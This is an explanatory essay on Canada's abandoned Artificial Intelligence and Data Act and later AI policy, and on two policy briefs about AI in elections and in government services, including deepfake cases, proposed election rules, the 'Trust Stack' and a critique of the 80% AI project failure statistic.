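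The best argument for leaving the details to regulations was speed. Parliament can take years to amend a statute, while a cabinet can change a regulation in months. ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced, and the original text had no separate rules for general-purpose systems like it. This supports the government's case, since any detailed list written in June 2022 would have become outdated. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the person updating the rules also had to enforce them.

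In the autumn of 2023, Champagne proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including software used for hiring, deciding who gets a service and recommending content online. The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems. The law firm Gowling WLG describes these duties as similar to those for high-risk systems. Companies that used machine learning models would have had to follow rules about data and publish "model cards", short documents that describe how a model works. Every regulated business would have needed an internal accountability framework.

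These changes addressed much of the objection about undefined duties. The company with the hiring software would have known that the Act covered it. The changes only partly addressed the objection about democratic oversight, because MPs could debate the seven classes but cabinet could still change the list later.

The amendments did much less about independence. They gave the commissioner a clearer role, but the commissioner and the industry department would still have shared enforcement. On 7 December 2023 a witness told the industry committee that this arrangement was open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The witness compared the department to nuclear agencies that have to promote and police the same technology (House of Commons of Canada, 2023). The Dais proposed a commissioner independent of the minister, ideally appointed by Parliament.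 That would have answered Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau's main complaint without giving up flexible regulations.

Critics disagreed about what to do next. Lévesque signed OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024), a set of proposals from civil liberties groups and researchers for repairing the bill. Martin-Bariteau did not sign it. In *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*, Sookman (2024) still considered the bill "deeply flawed" after the amendments.

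### The Online Harms Act

The government divided power differently in the Online Harms Act, a bill it introduced in February 2024 to make social media companies reduce the risk from harmful content.

The Online Harms Act differed from AIDA on the points that he and Lévesque had raised, and with it the government showed that it could write the main terms into a statute and give enforcement to a separate body. The bill listed seven kinds of harmful content, including material that sexually victimises children and intimate images shared without consent. A new Digital Safety Commission, separate from any minister's department, would have enforced the duties. The bill still left a good deal to regulations, including the size at which a platform would come under the Act. It would also have raised the criminal penalties for hate propaganda, which drew much of the public criticism.

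### After AIDA

Neither bill became law. A parliamentary committee was still studying AIDA when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, ending every government bill that had not passed. Stevenson and da Mota observe in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that AIDA had spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing an enforceable rule.

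Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that the bill's own shortcomings delayed it so long that it died. They criticise how closely the government tied it to economic development. Their explanation fits the record better than blaming the prorogation alone, since the government spent much of 2023 and 2024 rewriting a bill it had introduced without defining its central term.

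The government has not tried again. Its national strategy, "AI for All", published in June 2026, proposes no comprehensive AI statute. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the strategy confirms that the government is not considering one for now, though it leaves room for narrower laws on privacy, online harms and misinformation. Lawyers interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Lawyer, interpret the strategy the same way.

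Canada therefore regulates AI mostly through laws about other things. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists privacy, intellectual property, consumer protection, employment, human rights and negligence law, as well as a voluntary federal code for advanced generative AI. The federal banking regulator's guideline on model risk, which covers AI, takes effect in May 2027. An Ontario employer may have to disclose in a job posting that it uses AI. An applicant can bring a discrimination claim, but no federal AI statute requires a software company to check its product for bias before selling it.

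The 2021 book is now closer to current practice than AIDA ever was, because its contributors started from the same existing laws. Stevenson and da Mota think Canada should now focus on coordinating those laws before writing new ones. Coordination would help where two regulators' responsibilities overlap, but it can't create duties that no existing law contains.

Dropping the bill also left the argument about executive power unsettled. An article on the 2026 strategy in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, proposes judging countries less by how heavily they regulate AI than by whether law constrains the state's own power over it. AIDA's powers never came into force, so ministers can't misuse them. But ministers can still shape the industry through funding, government contracts and voluntary codes, and they can write the codes without a vote in Parliament.

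## Advice to governments on AI in elections and public services

In December 2024, a month before AIDA died in Parliament, Martin-Bariteau and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, brought a small group of specialists to Rome. They spent a week drafting advice on AI and elections for governments in general. A second group met in Rome a year later to write about AI in public administration. Their reports are the first two Global Policy Briefs on AI, a series that IVADO and the AI + Society Initiative publish together.

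### How the briefs are made

Régis directs social innovation and international policy at IVADO and co-directs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The two professors convene each group and pay part of the cost from their research chairs. An Italian society for international organisation hosts the group, and IVADO staff help with the writing. Each brief has six or seven pages of text, sets out four problems and recommends one action for each.

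Seven people signed the 2025 brief and eight signed the 2026 one. Neither brief identifies who wrote which part, so no single proposal can be credited to Martin-Bariteau. Besides the two organisers, only Jake Okechukwu Effoduh of Toronto Metropolitan University and Carlos Affonso Souza signed both. Souza leads the institute ITS Rio, where Martin-Bariteau was a fellow in 2015. The other signatories work in Colombia, Britain, France, Austria and South Korea, mostly at universities. Most of the signatories of each brief are lawyers. Neither brief estimates what its proposals would cost.

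The organisers presented the first brief on 10 February 2025, during the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is available in nine languages, according to the University of Ottawa's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025). Translations of the second brief include Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin.

### The evidence on elections

*AI in the Ballot Box*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, takes its main examples from Brazil, Romania and Gabon. In the six months before Brazil's October 2024 local elections, the Digital Forensic Research Lab counted at least 75 cases of politicians or their supporters using AI to make images, audio or video that promoted a candidate or attacked a rival. Five women running for office were targets of deepfake pornography (sexual images faked with AI).

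Seventy-five cases is few for a country with more than 5,500 municipalities, though researchers probably missed some, especially in private chats. Brazil's electoral court had also banned deepfakes from campaigns that February, which may have kept the number down but didn't stop the practice. The group mentions the ban only in the title of an article it cites, although the ban is directly relevant to the recommendation to prohibit misleading AI content.

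Romania is the most serious case and the hardest to assess. Its Foreign Intelligence Service reported that Russia had spread propaganda and AI-generated content through a large network of accounts, some also AI-generated. The Constitutional Court then annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right independent Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. The group also describes some 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral authority, which Russia "presumably" organised with the help of AI. This is much better evidence of foreign interference than of AI's contribution to it, since propaganda campaigns and cyberattacks were both possible before generative AI.

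Near the end of Gabon's 2023 election campaign, audio recordings appeared online that seemed to capture two opposition figures discussing strategy and foreign support. The president accused the opposition of planning an uprising, and the opposition called the recordings an "infamous use of AI". Voters had no easy way to tell whether someone had smeared the opposition with fake recordings or the opposition was dismissing real ones as fake. *When AI meets the ballot box* (2026), from Effoduh's university, Toronto Metropolitan University, uses a different Gabonese example, a genuine video of the president that many people dismissed as a deepfake.

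Tenove, McKay and Tworek conclude in *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections* that AI content has not yet decisively changed an election outcome, though they expect it to become a major challenge. They distinguish three harms: deception, pollution of the information system, and harassment. The distinction is useful because the Brazilian pornography, which can drive women out of politics, did harm whether or not it changed any votes.

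### Four proposals for elections

Régis and colleagues first propose that governments update their electoral rules. They want clear definitions of terms such as "synthetic data", a ban on misleading AI content meant to influence an election, and labels on AI-generated campaign material. Online platforms would have to label AI-generated political advertisements and remove harmful content. They also want the rules to cover chatbots, which can send voters to the wrong polling station. In a later test during the Scottish Parliament election, the British think tank Demos found factual errors in 34% of AI services' answers, according to *House of Commons Testimony* from CSDI, a research centre on democratic institutions at the University of British Columbia.

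Political parties should also adopt a code of conduct that commits them to label AI content, train their staff, refuse to spread misleading material and review their own use of AI after the vote. A party that fears its rivals will use deepfakes has a reason to use them first, and a shared promise can remove that reason if all the parties believe it. Five Swiss parties made a narrower promise in 2023, and European parties signed a code for the 2024 European Parliament elections.

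Voters may have little trust in voluntary codes. In a British Columbia survey reported by Policy Options (2024), 34.7% of respondents thought a voluntary code would be at least somewhat effective, compared with 63% for laws enforced by a body such as Elections BC. The survey did not test whether either approach works. The group itself calls a code only "a starting point".

The third proposal is an independent response team within each electoral authority, under judicial oversight. The team would include technical experts and party representatives, and would work both during and between elections. It would publish a response plan and rehearse it. Canada already has a panel of senior officials who can warn the public about a threat to a federal election, but a public inquiry found the threshold for a warning "very high". A team with a graduated plan could respond to smaller incidents.

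Martin-Bariteau also told The Wire Report that governments should plan ahead because countries without a procedure risk "overreacting" in a panic, and a last-minute emergency decision can restrict political expression (*AI researchers call on governments to adopt safeguards ahead of elections*).

Finally, governments would create the International AI Electoral Trustkeepers, a body of experts to help countries that lack the skills to detect an AI-driven attack. The Trustkeepers would monitor high-risk elections and send rapid-response teams. Governments would also agree on how to share evidence across borders, since the people behind an attack are often abroad. Martin-Bariteau suggested building on the United Nations' electoral assistance division. But the UN normally sends such help only when a government asks for it, and a government spreading deepfakes itself won't ask. The group doesn't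 explain who could call in the Trustkeepers in that case.

### What Canada did

Martin-Bariteau spoke to The Wire Report in February 2025, when a Canadian election was due by October. Bill C-65, which he thought would have made election offences "more applicable to digital contexts", had died in the same prorogation as AIDA. He hoped the parties would pass "a few important bills" together when Parliament resumed in March, but admitted that this "might be wishful thinking". Otherwise, he wanted the federal parties to agree on a code of conduct, which he considered the most likely step and perhaps the easiest.

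He was right to doubt Parliament. Prime Minister Mark Carney called the election the day before MPs were due back, and Canadians voted on 28 April 2025 under the existing law. There is no sign that the federal parties agreed on a code either. The political strategist Kareem Allam told CTV News (2025) that the parties used AI heavily behind the scenes to collect and analyse information. The kind of code the Rome group proposed would have allowed this use but required the parties to audit it.

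A year later, on 18 June 2026, the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* received royal assent. It extends an existing offence of impersonating candidates and election officials to deepfakes made with intent to mislead voters, which covers part of the brief's first proposal. When it introduced the bill, the government said it was responding to the public inquiry into foreign interference, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Commissioner of Canada Elections. It credited the same three when the bill became law, in a release carried by the Orange Leader.

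The Chief Electoral Officer recommended labels on AI election content in November 2024, before the Rome group met. The brief may have added to the pressure for reform, but its proposals overlapped with advice the government already had. Toronto Metropolitan University describes "international attention and uptake, including interest from Canadian policymakers", but doesn't name a policymaker or a measure.

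### Bans and political speech

A ban on misleading AI content restricts political speech, which democracies usually protect more strongly than any other kind. Régis and colleagues reply that new rules should be proportionate to the risk they are meant to prevent. Canadian courts already apply a similar test to laws that limit expression, asking whether the law has an important aim, whether it restricts more speech than it needs to, and whether it does more good than harm. Proportionality is therefore the right test, but whether a ban passes depends on its wording.

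A fake recording of a candidate telling supporters that polling day has moved is an easy case. Banning it would restrict almost no legitimate debate and may protect people's votes. An AI cartoon of a minister driving a bus off a cliff is also an easy case, because it is false but fools nobody. A video in which an AI copy of a candidate reads out something the candidate wrote ten years ago is harder to judge, because the fake recording conveys the candidate's real words.

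The group's proposed ban could cover all three. It would apply to AI content that portrays a candidate "falsely or misleadingly", with no exception for satire and no requirement of intent to deceive. Leaving out intent would be risky in Canada. In 2021 an Ontario court struck down a federal ban on certain false statements about candidates because Parliament had removed the requirement that the speaker know the statement was false.

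The 2026 Act is narrower. It requires intent to mislead and exempts parody and satire, according to the Government of Canada's summary. Critics still fear that it could apply to memes and cartoons, according to the Improve the News Foundation's digest of reactions (2026). As written, the exemption addresses most of this objection, but someone has to decide within hours, during a campaign, whether a clip is a joke, and a wrong decision can't be corrected after the vote. The brief's call for independent authorities with enough money and expertise may therefore do more to protect free speech than the word "proportionate".

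### *Governing with AI*

The second brief, which IVADO and the AI + Society Initiative published in March 2026, is about governments' own use of AI, a subject AIDA largely left out. Around 70% of countries report using AI in their internal processes. Canada's government used it to translate and summarise 11,000 submissions to a consultation on its AI strategy. The eight authors think governments should go ahead, even though they expect AI to make a badly run office worse. Waiting until every risk has gone, they argue, would widen the gap with the private sector and further weaken confidence in public services.

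Their first recommendation is to start with a problem people have and redesign the service before automating any of it. If an applicant has to give the same information to three offices, a chatbot that explains the three forms doesn't remove the repetition. Public servants should help design the new process, since they know the informal workarounds that keep the old one going. Governments should then run small trials, expand the ones that work and drop the rest.

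Martin-Bariteau put this more strongly in the University of Ottawa's announcement, where he called bottom-up, problem-driven planning "the only credible way to transform an administration with AI". But the brief itself contains good counterexamples, including X-Road, an Estonian-led system it praises for letting public databases exchange information, which 20 countries now use. Such a system needs common standards, which somebody at the centre has to set.

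The second recommendation is to train staff and create a central team that helps ministries choose, test and, if necessary, withdraw AI systems. Training matters because the person who formally makes a decision may just accept the system's output. Spanish police, for example, accepted their software's domestic violence risk score in 95% of cases.

Governments also depend on a few mostly American and Chinese companies, and often can't inspect what they buy. The paper proposes that several governments negotiate together, as some do for vaccines, so they can insist on audits and on the right to move their data to another supplier. The aim is for governments to keep working when one supplier fails, without having to build everything themselves. The paper cites two failures unrelated to AI: a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a fire that disabled 647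 South Korean government systems in 2025.

### A benefits decision and the Trust Stack

The brief's last recommendation is for governments to build a "Trust Stack", three layers of protection, on existing administrative law. Its main example of why people need this protection is an automated system in Michigan that wrongly accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud.

Suppose a cook loses a job in mid-May and claims benefits in June. The benefits software spreads the cook's spring wages evenly over April, May and June, so the cook appears to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The cook then receives a letter demanding repayment and a penalty.

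The information layer is meant to let the cook find out what happened. The letter would carry a label explaining that the agency used an automated system and how. A public register would list the system's purpose, data sources and known limitations, and the agency would have published an assessment of the system's likely effects before using it. If the register mentions that the software averages wages, the cook can work out the mistake. But a register describes the system, not the individual case, so the cook would still need the agency's reasons for its decision. The layer doesn't include individual reasons, though administrative law often requires them.

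The conflict resolution layer is meant to give people a way to correct a mistake once they know about it. The cook could complain to a helpdesk or an AI ombudsperson. The paper also recommends the "AI objection" from the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which cancels the automated decision and sends the case to a human without disadvantaging the person who objects. An official would then look at the pay slips and see that the wages stopped in May. But the Spanish figure is a reason for caution, because an official who trusts the software by habit might confirm the error. According to an index cited in the paper, only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government AI system harms someone.

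A successful objection helps one cook but doesn't change the wage calculation for anyone else. In the oversight layer, a body with members from civil society, universities, industry and unions would monitor the system continuously and could notice that hundreds of seasonal workers had won the same objection. The layer also protects whistleblowers and security researchers, the subject of Martin-Bariteau's Harvard fellowship, so an employee who knew about the faulty calculation could report it safely. The body would evaluate and improve systems but would have no explicit power to switch one off, so an agency could ignore its findings and keep collecting penalties.

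Parts of the stack already exist in Canada. The federal government launched a public register of its AI systems in November 2025, and it has required impact assessments for many automated decisions since 2020. Both policies came before the brief, and no government has publicly attributed a new policy to it.

### The 80% failure rate

The authors support their call for caution by citing statistics that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other projects. They apply the figure to AI projects in general, but the headline of a news item on the brief, *Over 80% of government AI projects fail* (2026), applied it to governments. The writer conceded near the end that the figure comes from industry. The same writer made the most direct criticism of the brief so far, that it is a set of recommendations and not an empirical study.

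The 80% figure looks weaker when traced to its sources. The brief relies mainly on a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The relevant chapter, *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, says only that "some estimates suggest" such a rate, and cites a 2024 study by the research institute RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 65 specialists about why projects fail, but they took the 80% from earlier work rather than measuring it, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear. Bojinov (2023) had also written in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* that "some estimates" went as high as 80%, without naming one. The brief calls these estimates "statistics", and the figure describes AI from 2023 or earlier.

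The brief's second source is a 2025 MIT report known for the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who went through the report, points out that 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool. A quarter of the other 20%, or 5% of all the companies, reported success within six months by a demanding standard, so the 95% failure figure seems to include companies that never ran a pilot.

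RAND's interviews are better evidence for the brief's main argument, that institutions matter more than technology. Only one of the five causes of failure found in the interviews was a real technical limit, and 84% of the interviewees from industry named leadership as the main cause, according to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026). However, the interviewees were data scientists and engineers, who may be more inclined to blame their managers than their own models.

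Nobody knows the failure rate for government AI projects. The OECD cites a European database of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI, 58% of which were still in planning, development or trials. When its researchers looked for updates on projects they had described earlier, they found few. The registers in the Trust Stack would fill only part of this gap, because they would list systems in use, not projects that ministries had abandoned.
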